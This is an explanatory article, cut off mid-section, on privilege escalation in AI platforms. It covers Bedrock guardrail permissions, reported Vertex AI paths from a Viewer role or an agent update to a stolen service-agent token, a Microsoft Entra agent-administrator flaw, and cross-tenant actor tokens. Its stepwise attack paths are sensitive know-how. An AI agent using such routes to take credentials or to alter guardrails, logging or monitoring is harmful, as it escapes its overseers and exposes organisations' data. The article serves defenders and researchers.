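# Privilege escalation in AI platforms through administrator accounts, tokens and policy changes

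## How access to an AI platform is granted, and who can change it

An AI platform is a service, such as Google Vertex AI or Amazon Bedrock, on which organisations build, run and govern AI models and agents. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks with other software. Privilege escalation means gaining permissions that an account was not meant to have. An outsider with a stolen password, an employee or a misdirected agent can do it.

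Attackers have long used privilege escalation, usually to get private data or control of machines. On an AI platform, they can also use it to reach the settings that determine which requests a model refuses, whether its conversations are recorded, and who can change either of these. An intruder who reaches those settings can change how an AI system behaves for everyone who uses it, without access to the model's internals.

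### What a platform holds

Much of what a platform stores is data, such as training sets, documents for a model to search, and records of past conversations. It also runs workloads, such as a deployed model answering requests or an agent working through a task. Its policy objects are the stored settings that govern an AI system. These include logging rules, access policies, guardrails (configurable filters on a model's inputs and outputs), and system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any user's message).

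Permission to change a policy object, such as a guardrail, has wider effects than permission to use a model. A user who calls a model gets one reply, and the guardrail checks that exchange. An edit to the guardrail affects every later exchange that depends on it, and the people using the model may never notice. If the person who can edit the guardrail can also delete the logging rule, they could stop the platform from recording the contents of those exchanges.

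Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives each of these operations its own permission. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock* labels calling a model and applying a guardrail as "Read", and updating or deleting a guardrail, a logging configuration, a stored prompt or an agent as "Write". These labels are too coarse to rely on because "Write" also covers ending a chat session and re-ranking search results. An administrator who grants every "Write" action so that a program can manage its sessions also allows it to update or delete guardrails.

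A careful organisation grants the right to create, update and delete guardrails separately from the right to call models through them. AWS's *Set up permissions to use Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* contains a sample policy for each. But AWS also offers a ready-made policy, AmazonBedrockFullAccess, that lets its holder create, read, update and delete all kinds of Bedrock resources. A team that attaches it to a developer's account to get a prototype working also lets that developer change or delete the guardrails.

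### Identities, roles and permissions

An identity is any account that can hold permissions, whether a person, a program or an AI agent uses it. A program's identity is called a service account. Google calls the service accounts it manages service agents, and Microsoft's nearest equivalent to a service account is the service principal. A role is a named set of permissions that an administrator can give to an identity. Role-based access control (RBAC) means giving identities roles instead of granting them permissions one by one.

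The usual mathematical description comes from Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*. It starts from a set of users U, a set of roles R and a set of permissions P, and links them with two assignments:

- UA ⊆ U × R, the pairs (u, r) in which user u holds role r
- PA ⊆ P × R, the pairs (p, r) in which role r contains permission p

The permissions of one user are then the union over that user's roles:

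permissions(u) = ⋃ { p : (p, r) ∈ PA }, taken over every r with (u, r) ∈ UA

Suppose the "developer" role grants permission to call a model and to apply a guardrail, and the "reviewer" role grants permission to read logs. Someone with both roles has all three permissions. If an administrator adds "update guardrail" to the reviewer role, every reviewer gains that permission at once, including any the administrator had forgotten about.

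Sandhu and colleagues count only the permissions of the roles a user has switched on in the current session, so a user with a powerful role can leave it off until it is needed. For security purposes, it is safer to count the permissions of every role the account holds, since an intruder who controls the account can switch on any of them. Sandhu and colleagues had human users in mind but noted that a user could also be one of many "intelligent autonomous agents", and an AI agent with a service account fits their model unchanged.

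The formula describes access at a single moment, so somebody must be able to change U, R, P and the two assignments. Sandhu and colleagues call the permissions to make these changes administrative permissions, and in their management model only administrative roles can contain them. They give an example from mainframe computers, where an operator could access every resource but could not change anyone's permissions. That was done by a security officer, who had no access to the resources.

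Policy objects fit this division badly. A guardrail is not a user, a role or an assignment, so the 1996 definition treats it as an ordinary resource and the right to edit it as an ordinary permission. In effect, though, that right is closer to an administrative permission. An organisation that guards its access rules closely and treats everything else as day-to-day work will guard its guardrails and system prompts too loosely.

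*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001), written for the US standards institute, included separation of duty. An organisation names a set of roles and a number n, and no user may hold n or more roles from the set. With n = 2 and the roles "guardrail editor" and "guardrail approver", nobody can both write a change and approve it. Ferraiolo and colleagues also thought the ability to list a role's permissions was highly desirable, but they left it optional for basic RBAC systems because many well-accepted systems lacked it. Without such a list, it is hard to find out who can edit a guardrail.

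### Tokens, signatures and keys

A program normally sends a token with each request instead of a password. A token is a piece of data that proves an identity's right to access a service, usually for a limited time. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for this, a program first obtains consent from the resource's owner, then exchanges that consent for a token at an authorisation server. It presents the token to the service that holds the resource, which checks the token and serves the request.

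The basic kind of token is the bearer token, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines as one that works equally well for anyone who has it. The service requires no further proof, so a thief who copies the token has the access it carries for as long as it remains valid. Jones and Hardt warn in particular against putting tokens in web addresses, because browsers and servers keep addresses in their histories and logs.

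A digital signature protects a token against forgery. The issuer computes the signature from the token's contents with a secret key, so if anyone alters the contents, say to extend the expiry time, the signature no longer matches and the service should reject the token. *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) specifies a format in which a token is a compact set of statements that the issuer can sign in this way. The signature proves only that the token is genuine, so it does not prevent someone from using a stolen one.

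A token can also carry a scope, which limits the services it may be used for and so reduces what a thief can do with it. (The standards also call the list of intended services the "audience".) Scope works only if each service checks it. Jones and Hardt describe an attack in which someone presents a token issued for one service to a different service, which wrongly accepts it. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, the current guidance, published in January 2025 by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, requires each service that receives a token restricted in this way to check, on every request, that the issuer meant the token for that service.

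Short token lifetimes also help, and Jones and Hardt recommend an hour or less. A stronger measure is to tie the token to its sender. The sender must then prove knowledge of a separate secret each time they use the token, so a copied token is useless by itself. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend this for access tokens but do not require it.

An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to prove that it is allowed access. Anyone who holds the key can use it, as with a bearer token. API keys often stay valid for longer than well-designed tokens, so a key left in a configuration file a year ago may still work today.

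### How Amazon layers its policies

Large platforms rarely rely on one list of permissions. Amazon's system has several layers, and in simplified form AWS allows an action only if all of the following hold:

- the identity's own policy grants the action
- the identity's permissions boundary, if it has one, also allows it
- the organisation-wide policy, if there is one, also allows it
- no policy in any layer explicitly denies it

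The permitted actions are those that the identity's policy, the boundary and the organisation-wide policy all allow and that none of them explicitly denies. If there is no boundary or organisation-wide policy, the missing layer restricts nothing. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* also describes the layers as intersections that an explicit denial overrides. The system refuses requests by default, and according to AWS (2025) it checks every applicable policy for explicit denials before it checks for grants.

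A permissions boundary limits what one identity's own policy can grant and grants nothing by itself, according to AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* (IAM is Amazon's identity and access management system). Boundaries are commonly used when developers create roles for their programs. A program can take on a role and act with its permissions, so without a boundary a developer might create a role with more permissions than her own account. AWS describes a central team that lets developers create roles only with a boundary attached.

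An organisation-wide policy is a central rule that limits every account in an organisation, including each account's administrators. Amazon's version for controlling access is called a service control policy.

Take a developer who tries to delete a guardrail on Bedrock. The outcome depends on the layers above her:

| Her own policy | Her permissions boundary | Organisation-wide policy | Outcome |
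|---|---|---|---|
| Call models and apply guardrails | None | Allows everything | Refused: nothing grants the deletion |
| All Bedrock actions | Call models and apply guardrails | Allows everything | Refused: the boundary leaves it out |
| All Bedrock actions | None | Denies deleting guardrails | Refused: an explicit denial applies |
| All Bedrock actions | None | Allows everything | The guardrail is gone |

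The result in the third row would be the same if she were the administrator of her account. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, however, a central rule of this kind does not bind the organisation's management account or the special roles through which Amazon's own services act. If someone disables these policies for the whole organisation and later turns them back on, only the default policy returns, which allows everything, and somebody has to reattach the old restrictions by hand.

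The simplified rule also leaves out policies that an administrator attaches to a resource instead of an identity. AWS gives the example of a user named Nikhil whose boundary does not mention the service that stores secrets. If a policy attached to one secret names Nikhil as a permitted reader, he can read that secret, because leaving a service out of a boundary does not block a direct grant to a user in the same account. His boundary explicitly denies him access to the storage area for logs, so a similar grant there would have no effect. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock works with IAM* confirms that guardrails can also have resource policies. For important settings, explicitly denying an action is safer than leaving it off the list of allowed actions.

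Amazon's term is easy to confuse with permission boundary testing, which means trying, as each identity, the actions the platform should refuse and recording whether it refuses them. A tester might sign in as the developer in the table and attempt the deletion. The test checks the combined effect of every layer, on any vendor's platform, whether or not anyone has set an Amazon permissions boundary.

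### Escalation by flaw and by design

Some escalation depends on a software flaw that stops the platform from enforcing its own rules. For example, the platform might accept a token issued for another service. The vendor can fix such flaws in the code. In other cases, the software works as intended and the rules allow every step, so the customer has to change who holds which permissions. A chain of permitted steps from an identity's current permissions to greater ones is called an escalation path.

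AWS's documentation gives an example in which an administrator, María, wants a colleague, Zhang, to create user accounts for her. To limit the access he can gain, she lets him create users only if he gives them a permissions boundary that she has written. He may not edit her boundary policies, remove a boundary from any user, or change her account. Zhang can still create a user who can open stored files that he cannot open himself, and AWS notes that María "effectively trusts Zhang" with that storage. He can also reset passwords and issue access keys for every user except María, so he could gain access through any existing user who has more rights than he does. Whether this counts as privilege escalation depends on what María meant Zhang to be able to do, which the policy files do not record.

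Another pattern, the confused deputy, falls somewhere between a flaw and a design choice. A confused deputy is a program with more rights than its caller that is led to use them on the caller's behalf. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its engineers had given a compiler, the program that turns source code into runnable form, the right to write in its own directory so that it could keep a file of usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the right to write there, and the billing information was lost.

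Hardy considered the possible culprits and could not blame any of them. The code that wrote the output was correct when it was written, and became dangerous only when somebody later gave the compiler an extra right. He thought the fundamental problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its caller and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare first added a way to switch between the two, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred to replace file names with capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry the right to write to it. The user would then have needed to supply a capability for the billing file, and did not have one.

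Many programs on an AI platform are in the compiler's position, because service accounts act for many users and often hold more rights than any of them. Semgrep's essay *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that AI agents will multiply confused deputies at "superhuman rates". This is a security vendor's forecast rather than a measurement, but the mechanism is clear, because an agent takes requests from one party and acts with the rights of another.

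Any list of that user's own permissions would have suggested that Hardy's billing file was safe from them. A list of who can delete a guardrail today has the same weakness, because it leaves out anyone who can create a stronger account, copy a service account's token or get a program to make the change. Sandhu and colleagues observed that the consequences of even fairly simple rules for passing on rights are often difficult to analyse, and no procedure can determine them for every possible system. For a particular platform, though, a defender can ask whether anyone starting from a specific identity could gain the ability to change a specific policy.

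## Google Vertex AI: how a read-only user could obtain a service account's token

On Google's Vertex AI, a user with a read-only role could open an administrator's command line on a running machine and copy the token of a much more powerful service account. Shparaga and Hasson (2026), of the security company XM Cyber, described this path in *Double Agent* in January, and a second one that starts from permission to update an AI agent. Google told them that the services were "working as intended", and in mid-2026 its documentation still listed most of the defaults they had criticised.

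### Why Google attaches an identity to the machine

Google groups a customer's data, machines and permissions into projects. Code that a customer runs on Vertex AI usually needs other resources in the project, such as a training set in a storage bucket (a named container for files) or a table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The code therefore needs an identity with permission to access them, which by default is a service agent. According to Google Cloud's guide to custom service accounts, training code runs under the Custom Code Service Agent unless the customer chooses another account.

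The default lets a developer start a training job without first working out which buckets it will read. These accounts presumably have permissions across the whole project because Google cannot know in advance which data a customer's code will need. Administrators can easily overlook these accounts. Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* tells administrators to tick the "Include Google-provided role grants" box before they look for a service agent on the permissions page.

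A program on a Google Cloud machine gets its token by querying the metadata service at an internal address, so developers don't have to store a password or key in their code. But someone who can run code on the machine can also request the token and, because it is a bearer token, use it elsewhere.

The formula for a user's permissions therefore needs an extra term. If user u can run code on a machine to which service account s is attached, u can do everything in

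permissions(u) ∪ (permissions(s) ∩ scope(t))

where t is the token that the machine hands out for s. For the users in XM Cyber's two paths, the second part was much larger than the first.

### Ray: from the Viewer role to an administrator's shell

Ray is a software library for spreading AI work over many machines. A Ray cluster has worker nodes, which do the computing, and a head node, which coordinates them. When a customer creates a cluster on Vertex AI, Google attaches the Custom Code Service Agent to the head node by default. Shparaga and Hasson's path went as follows:

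1. The attacker signs in to an account with the Vertex AI Viewer role. This role includes permission to list clusters and read their details.
2. In Google's web console, the attacker opens the page of a running Ray cluster and finds a link labelled "Head node interactive shell".
3. The link opens a command line on the head node with root rights, which are those of the machine's administrator.
4. From that command line, the attacker asks the metadata service for the service agent's token.

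Every step uses a feature Google built, and none requires malware. The two permissions in the first step are enough for the attack, so a custom role that contains them carries the same risk as the Viewer role.

With the token, a Viewer could read and write storage buckets, logs and BigQuery data. If a project keeps its training data in a bucket, someone who can alter the files can influence the next model trained on them, even without access to the policy objects.

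The service agent's role also included permissions to issue tokens for service accounts and sign data on their behalf. An attacker who could use these permissions might have gained access to other service accounts in the project. Shparaga and Hasson tested this and found that the token's limited scope blocked identity-management operations.

Google sets stricter conditions for the same kind of shell on ordinary training jobs. Google Cloud's *Monitor and debug training with an interactive shell* states that users need permission to create, read and cancel these jobs, and the Viewer role includes only the read permission. If the customer has attached its own service account to the job, the user also needs the "actAs" permission for that account. Google deliberately gives the shell the job's credentials so that developers can find out why their code cannot open a particular file. When Google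 Cloud presented the shell to customers, it named the permissions for training jobs as the safeguard.

By default, each Ray cluster has a public internet address through which developers can send it work. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Ray cluster on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, only people with at least the User role, one step above Viewer, can use that address. A Viewer who could not submit work this way could still become root on the cluster's head node through the console.

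### Agent Engine: from updating an agent to acting as it

Agent Engine is the part of Vertex AI that hosts agents. With Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a developer writes the agent's logic and its tools in Python. A tool is a function the model can call, for example to look up an exchange rate. The deployment software packs the code into a file and uploads it to a staging bucket. Agent Engine then runs the code on a Google-managed machine. Google calls the deployed agent a reasoning engine, and by default it runs under the Reasoning Engine Service Agent.

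The second path starts from the permission to update a reasoning engine:

1. The attacker replaces an existing agent's code with a version in which one tool contains extra instructions. Shparaga and Hasson hid theirs in a currency converter.
2. Someone asks the agent a question that makes it call the tool. This can be the attacker or an ordinary user.
3. The extra instructions run on the agent's machine and give the attacker a command line there.
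4. The attacker asks the metadata service for the service agent's token.

Shparaga and Hasson then looked for the smallest set of permissions the attack required. They found that the staging bucket could be a public bucket owned by any account, so the attacker needed no storage permissions in the victim's project.

This attacker needs more than read-only access, because a Viewer in Google's predefined roles can list agents and send them questions but cannot update them. The attacker likely starts with a developer's account, either their own or a stolen one.

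According to Shparaga and Hasson, the token could be used to read chat sessions, the memories that agents keep between conversations, and the files in the project's storage buckets. The permissions they list also allow creating, changing and deleting memories, and adding events to sessions. An intruder might therefore alter what an agent remembers about a user, and so how it answers that user later, although the researchers do not report trying this. The listed permissions allow only reading for files, and they allow adding log entries but not deleting them.

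Google creates one Reasoning Engine Service Agent per project, and every agent without its own account shares it. If a travel assistant and a payroll assistant run in the same project under this default identity, code planted in the travel assistant can read the payroll assistant's conversations, even if the customer thinks of them as separate systems.

### What else the default identity could read

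In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Double Agents*, which examined the same service agent from another starting point. The researchers deployed a new agent with a tool that fetched the service agent's credentials and included them in its reply, so any call to the new agent returned the token.

They also considered how a customer might deploy such an agent unknowingly. Developers share ready-built agents, and an attacker could publish one that does something useful but also steals the token. The attacker would then need no account in the customer's project. Restricting the permission to update agents would not prevent this, because a trusted developer would deploy the agent.

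With the token, the researchers could read all the data in every storage bucket in the customer's project. The service agent also had access to Google's private repositories holding the container images (packaged software) from which Google runs Agent Engine. An ordinary customer account was refused access to these repositories. The researchers downloaded several images and could list others that they had not known about.

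The token also gave access to storage in the Google-managed project that hosted the researchers' agent. One file there contained the names of internal Google projects and a restricted bucket, which the researchers tried and failed to open.

Changing those images would have been far more serious than reading them, because a modified image could run in many customers' projects. Unit 42 raised this with Google, which said that controls prevent the service agent from altering production images and that nobody can override those controls. Unit 42 does not describe testing this itself.

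Unit 42 had earlier reported a related problem in *ModeLeak*, published in November 2024. Its researchers ran code in a Vertex AI training job and used the permissions of the job's service agent to reach data across the project. Separately, they showed that a malicious model, once deployed, could copy out a customer's other fine-tuned models. Google fixed both problems.

### Why broad scopes did not open Gmail or Drive

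The token in Unit 42's study had scopes that customers could not edit, covering Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive as well as cloud services. These scopes alone did not let a stolen token open an organisation's email or files. The service agent also needed permission to reach the mailbox or file, which Google does not give it by default.

The Ray path shows the opposite case, in which the identity had a permission that its token could not use:

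| Stolen token | Operation | Identity has permission? | Token's scope covers it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray head node | Read and write storage | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Ray head node | Issue tokens for service accounts | Yes | No | Refused |
| Agent Engine | Read storage | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Agent Engine | Open Gmail or Drive | No, by default | Yes | Refused |

In both refusals, only one of the two limits blocked access. If an administrator later gives the service agent access to a Drive folder so that an agent can answer questions about its contents, anyone who steals the token can read the folder too, because the scope already allows it. Unit 42 calls this a latent risk, and that seems right. A narrower default scope would have blocked access to the folder until someone deliberately widened both limits.

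### Whether this is privilege escalation

Shparaga and Hasson call both paths vulnerabilities and describe them as confused-deputy attacks. They say Google replied that the services were working as intended. Google also passed their report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. They give no further detail on Google's reasoning.

There is a reasonable case for Google's position, at least for Agent Engine. The service exists to run customers' code, and that code has to run under some identity. Someone allowed to replace an agent's code is allowed to decide what the agent does, including how it uses its permissions. On this view, the customer chose to trust that person when it let them update agents, much as María trusted Zhang in Amazon's example.

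Google documents part of this in *Agent Platform access control with IAM*, which states that permission to create a reasoning engine implies read access to the project's stored files through the service agent. Google also warns there that creating training jobs "effectively grants editor-level access" to services such as storage and BigQuery.

However, the warning about agents is incomplete. It mentions the permission to create a reasoning engine but not the permission to update one, which was all Shparaga and Hasson needed. An administrator who had read the warning could withhold the create permission, grant the update permission, and wrongly believe that the stored files were safe.

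The same defence works poorly for Ray. Google describes the Viewer role as granting access to view resources, which does not suggest root on a machine or write access to storage. Google also requires more than view access before a user can open a comparable shell in a training job. The Ray path looks like a missing permission check, which Google could fix by requiring a stronger permission for the shell. The Agent Engine path exists mainly because the default account has too many permissions. Google could close it by giving new agents fewer permissions by default, but some customers' agents would probably stop working until an administrator granted them what they needed.

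Both research teams worked in environments they controlled, and neither reports that a real attacker had used these paths. Both work for companies that sell products for finding or blocking such problems, which is a reason for some caution about their language. Google's published role lists, however, confirm the central facts about permissions.

### Giving the code an account of its own

Google recommended to Unit 42 that customers replace the default service agent with their own service account. The customer creates the account, grants it only the roles the code needs, and selects it when deploying the agent or creating the cluster. For example, an agent that answers questions from one bucket of product manuals would get permission to read that bucket and little else. Someone who planted code in the agent could still take its token, but the token would give access only to the manuals and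 whatever else the agent needed.

If a training job runs under a separate service account, a colleague must also have the "actAs" permission on that account to open the job's shell. Separate accounts also let administrators treat two jobs in the same project differently.

Google Cloud lists several limits on the remedy:

- A project can use at most 20 custom service accounts per region for each service, so a company with hundreds of agents in one project cannot give each its own.
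- When a model processes a large batch of requests at once, Vertex AI still uses the service agent to reach storage and BigQuery, even if the customer has configured another account.
- A customer who wants to use its own account for a deployed model must first make one of Google's service agents an administrator of that account.

Google also offers a newer option, agent identity, which gives an agent its own identity with only the permissions the customer grants it. Google already offered this option in November 2025, two months before XM Cyber published its findings, but the shared service agent was the default. Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* still marks agent identity as a preview.

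None of these options stops a Viewer from opening the shell on a Ray cluster. To prevent this, Shparaga and Hasson advise customers to review who has the Viewer role and limit the two cluster permissions to people who need access to the machines. In practice, this means writing a custom read-only role without those permissions. They also advise granting the permission to update agents sparingly and turning on Google's threat detection for Agent Engine.

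Google's VPC Service Controls can also help by letting a customer draw a perimeter around its cloud services. An agent inside the perimeter cannot reach the public internet, so planted code could not connect to an attacker's server. Customers can easily leave a gap, though. According to Google's guide to the interactive shell, they must add both the notebooks service and the AI platform to the list of restricted services. Otherwise users can open shells from machines outside the perimeter.

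### What Google has changed since

Google has folded Vertex AI into a product called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, as ITPro's *Google expands Gemini Enterprise, consolidates Vertex AI services to simplify agent deployment* reported. Google's documentation now uses both names.

Google also changed how the ADK deploys agents, and Unit 42 notes that its own original demonstration code may no longer work. Unit 42 does not describe the change, so it is unclear whether it made the token harder to obtain or only broke that code. Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and how it uses them. By 12 March 2026, Google Cloud's *Vertex AI access control with IAM* already included the warning that creating an agent implies access to stored files.

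The default permissions have stayed much the same. In July 2026 the Viewer role still contained both permissions that Shparaga and Hasson had used. The Reasoning Engine Service Agent could still list and read all the project's buckets, and agents still ran under that identity unless the customer chose another. On Ray clusters, a custom service account was still optional.

Between March and July, Google added permissions to the ordinary User role to create, change and delete "semantic governance policies", which, judging by the name, are rules for what agents may do. In July, the Custom Code Service Agent had the same permissions and another to disable agent monitoring. Shparaga and Hasson's account does not cover these permissions, so it is not known whether a token from a Ray cluster could be used to change such a policy. If the token's scope allowed it, a Viewer, who should only be able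 to read the project, could rewrite the rules for its agents.

The Reasoning Engine Service Agent gained permissions for Model Armor, Google's service for screening prompts and responses. Its role lets it apply the filters but not edit them.

In September 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for the platform did not mention either team's findings. The two entries from that year concern other flaws, both of which Google has fixed. One let an outsider run code in customers' environments by creating storage buckets with predictable names before the customers did. The other let an attacker hide a script in model evaluation results, and the script ran in the notebook of anyone who opened them.

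The missing bulletin does not prove that the Ray shell is still open to Viewers. Google could have added a check behind the link without changing the role, and it would have had little reason to issue a bulletin for something it regarded as intended. A customer can test this by signing in with an account that has only the Viewer role and trying the link on a running cluster. A fix may not reach existing clusters until customers replace them, because Google does not upgrade them automatically. Google recommends deleting and recreating clusters at least every 30 days.

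## Microsoft Entra: an administrator role that reached too far, and tokens accepted across organisations

Until April 2026, a Microsoft Entra ID role meant to cover only AI agents let its holder take over the identity of almost any application in the organisation, including those with full administrative rights. Microsoft treated this finding as a flaw and fixed it, whereas Google had told XM Cyber that its services were working as intended. In July 2025, Microsoft had fixed a worse flaw in the same directory that let an outsider act as the administrator of an organisation where they had no account.

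### The directory behind Microsoft's cloud

Entra ID, formerly Azure Active Directory, is the directory where an organisation keeps its users, groups, applications and administrative roles. It also issues the tokens that these users and applications present to Microsoft 365, Microsoft's cloud platform Azure, and other companies' software that accepts Entra sign-ins. Each organisation has its own section of the directory, called a tenant. A tenant's Global Administrators can change almost anything in it.

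When a developer registers an application, Entra creates two records. The application object defines the application, and the service principal is the identity the application uses to sign in and hold roles in one tenant. If another organisation uses the same application, its tenant gets a separate service principal. Companies use service principals to run much of their automated work, such as releasing software and operating security tools, so some of these identities have more rights than any ordinary employee.

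Microsoft has since added a kind of identity for AI agents, to distinguish their actions from those of people and other programs and to keep them out of the most critical roles. Each agent identity comes from a blueprint, a template that can produce many of them. According to Microsoft, an agent identity has its own permissions and appears under its own name in the logs, but only the blueprint has credentials, which Entra uses to issue tokens for all its agents. A travel assistant and a payroll assistant from the same blueprint can therefore have different permissions, unlike two agents that share Google's default account. But anyone who steals the blueprint's credentials can act as both assistants.

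Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* explains that new agents in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, receive these identities automatically once a customer enables the feature. Microsoft also publishes instructions for using the identities with agents on Amazon Bedrock.

Microsoft blocks agents from holding many of the most privileged roles. Compass Security (2026) reviewed the system in June and found that an agent could not become a Global Administrator but could still become an Exchange Administrator, with control of the organisation's email system. These restrictions cover only the roles an agent can hold, so they did not constrain the people who administer agents.

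### From managing agents to owning an application

Microsoft created the Agent ID Administrator role for people who manage agent identities and blueprints, and its documentation limited the role to agent-related objects. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, published in April 2026 by a company that sells identity security, described a way to go well beyond that limit:

1. The attacker signs in to an account with the Agent ID Administrator role and looks for a service principal with powerful permissions.
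2. The attacker adds their own account to that service principal's list of owners.
3. As an owner, the attacker adds a new credential, such as a secret, to the service principal.
4. The attacker uses the credential to sign in as the application.

Entra lets applications have owners so that someone close to an application can maintain it, for example by replacing a credential that is about to expire. The Agent ID Administrator role did not itself let its holder add credentials to ordinary applications. Silverfort found that the test account could add them only after becoming an owner, so the right to change owners was enough to gain the right to add credentials.

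In the company's demonstration, a test user with only this role took over a service principal that held the Global Administrator role and signed in as it. Microsoft bans agents from becoming Global Administrators, but the ban did not apply because the service principal belonged to an application that was not an agent.

For a user u with the role, the permissions within reach were

permissions(u) ∪ ⋃ permissions(s), taken over every service principal s whose owners u could change

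The attacker could request new tokens for any service that the application was allowed to use, whereas on Google's Ray clusters the scope of a single token had limited the attacker. A stolen token expires, often within hours, but an added credential works until it expires or someone removes it. The application's existing credentials keep working, so its users would notice nothing.

### Why the role covered ordinary applications

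Microsoft built agent identities as a subtype of the existing service principal, marked "agent". Many service principals have nothing to do with agents.

The role included permission to change the owners of agent identities and of the service principals that represent blueprints in a tenant. Silverfort thinks that Entra applied these permissions to service principals in general, without properly checking their subtype. In effect, the role let its holders change the owner of any application or agent service principal in the tenant, when it should have been limited to the agent-related ones.

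The researchers inferred this explanation from the system's behaviour, not from Microsoft's code, but another of their tests is consistent with it. When they tried to make themselves owners of an ordinary application object, Entra blocked them. Blueprints are themselves a kind of application object, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026), so Microsoft had reused an existing type there too, but the restriction on application objects still held. Reusing the service principal made the mistake possible, but a missing check probably caused it. *How to think about Service Principals*, from Semperis, another identity security company, makes the same point that the system has to explicitly enforce the distinction between agent identities and ordinary service principals.

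An administrator could not have found this flaw by reading the role's list of permissions, because the relevant entries correctly named only agent identities and blueprints. The mathematical description of role-based access control does not account for such flaws either, because it assumes that the platform enforces each permission as written. Permission boundary testing could have found the flaw if a tester with the Agent ID Administrator role had tried to change the owner of an ordinary application.

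Microsoft's documentation described the role as privileged, but Entra's administration pages did not, so an administrator might have assigned it with less care than it needed. Microsoft told Silverfort that it would correct the discrepancy.

### How many organisations it could have affected

Silverfort found that about 99% of its customers' tenants had at least one privileged service principal. A little more than half used agent identities, and almost half of those had more than 100. Silverfort did not publish how many tenants it examined, and companies that buy identity security products may not be typical.

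The 99% figure counts tenants that had a worthwhile target, not tenants that were open to attack, because an attacker also needed to control an account with the Agent ID Administrator role. The researchers noted that few organisations were using the role yet, but they gave no figure for how many had assigned it, which would be more useful. The flaw would have mattered much more a year or two later, once companies had appointed people to manage hundreds of agents.

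Microsoft took a little over six weeks from discovery to complete the fix:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Silverfort identifies the flaw |
| 1 March | Silverfort reports it to Microsoft |
| 26 March | Microsoft confirms the behaviour |
| 4 April | The fix reaches pre-release, and the path stops working in Silverfort's tests |
| 9 April | Microsoft confirms that the fix is in place everywhere |

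Agent identities were still a preview feature during this period. Microsoft made them generally available by 1 May, about three weeks after the fix. According to The Hacker News, a holder of the role who tries to change the owner of a service principal unrelated to agents now gets a "Forbidden" error.

Neither Silverfort nor The Hacker News reports that an attacker used the flaw, but neither says that anyone searched for such attacks. Entra's audit logs record changes of owner and new credentials, so an organisation that assigned the role before 9 April can check them for cases where an Agent ID Administrator made someone the owner of an ordinary application. A credential added by such an owner might still work, since blocking new changes of owner does not by itself remove old credentials.

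The fix also leaves owners with the same power over their applications. If an application has Global Administrator rights, its legitimate owner can still add a credential and sign in as the application, and so can an intruder who steals the owner's password. The Application Administrator role gives similar control over applications by design. Silverfort therefore recommends auditing privileged service principals and setting alerts for new owners and credentials. It makes sense to protect an owner's account as strictly as the application it controls.

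### Actor tokens and the missing tenant check

An attacker needed an account with the Agent ID Administrator role in the victim's tenant to exploit that role's flaw. In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found another flaw that required no account there. He wrote in *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) that it could have given him control of almost every Entra tenant in the world. It was a general identity flaw and did not depend on any AI feature.

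The flaw involved actor tokens, which are undocumented tokens that let one Microsoft service act for a user when it contacts another. For example, the email service Exchange might need to fetch something for a user from the file service SharePoint. Exchange obtains an actor token signed by Entra and places it inside a second token that names the user. This outer token is unsigned, but the receiving service accepts it because the actor token inside is genuine.

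Anyone with an actor token can therefore put any user's identifier in the outer token, as often as they like for 24 hours. This gave Exchange a great deal of power even within one organisation. An administrator of any tenant could also obtain such a token by adding a credential to the service principal that represents Exchange there, and an attacker could become an administrator by setting up their own tenant.

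The tokens should at least have worked only in the tenant that they came from. Both the actor token a and the outer token o name a tenant, so a service that receives them should accept the request only if all of these hold:

- the signature on a is valid and a has not expired
- a and o are both meant for this service
- tenant(a) = tenant(o)
- the user named in o exists in tenant(o)

The Azure AD Graph, an old interface through which programs read and change the directory, did not enforce the third condition. Mollema found this while testing variations of the tokens for a conference talk. He changed the tenant in the outer token to one where he had no account and expected a refusal. Instead, the interface returned an error saying that it could not find the user. He then used the identifier of a real user in that tenant and received the tenant's data.

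Acting as a Global Administrator took only a little more work. The attacker needed the victim's tenant number, which is public, and the internal number of any one user. Microsoft had issued user numbers in sequence, so an attacker could have guessed a valid one in minutes to hours. Acting as that user, the attacker could normally look up the administrators and their numbers, then put an administrator's number in a new outer token around the same actor token.

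Guest accounts offered a quicker way to spread. When an employee of one company is a guest in another company's tenant, the guest record contains the employee's ID number from their home tenant. An attacker who could read one tenant could therefore enter the home tenants of all its guests, and continue from there. Mollema estimated that an attacker with one actor token could have gathered the information needed to compromise most tenants within minutes. He tested the individual steps in his own tenants but never ran the whole chain. He thought Microsoft's separate national clouds were probably safe from an attack that started in the ordinary cloud, because they use different signing keys.

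Customers could not have prevented any of this. Many organisations use Entra's Conditional Access policies to require, for example, a second proof of identity or a company laptop at sign-in. Actor tokens bypassed these policies, and nobody could revoke one during the 24 hours it was valid.

### What the logs would have shown

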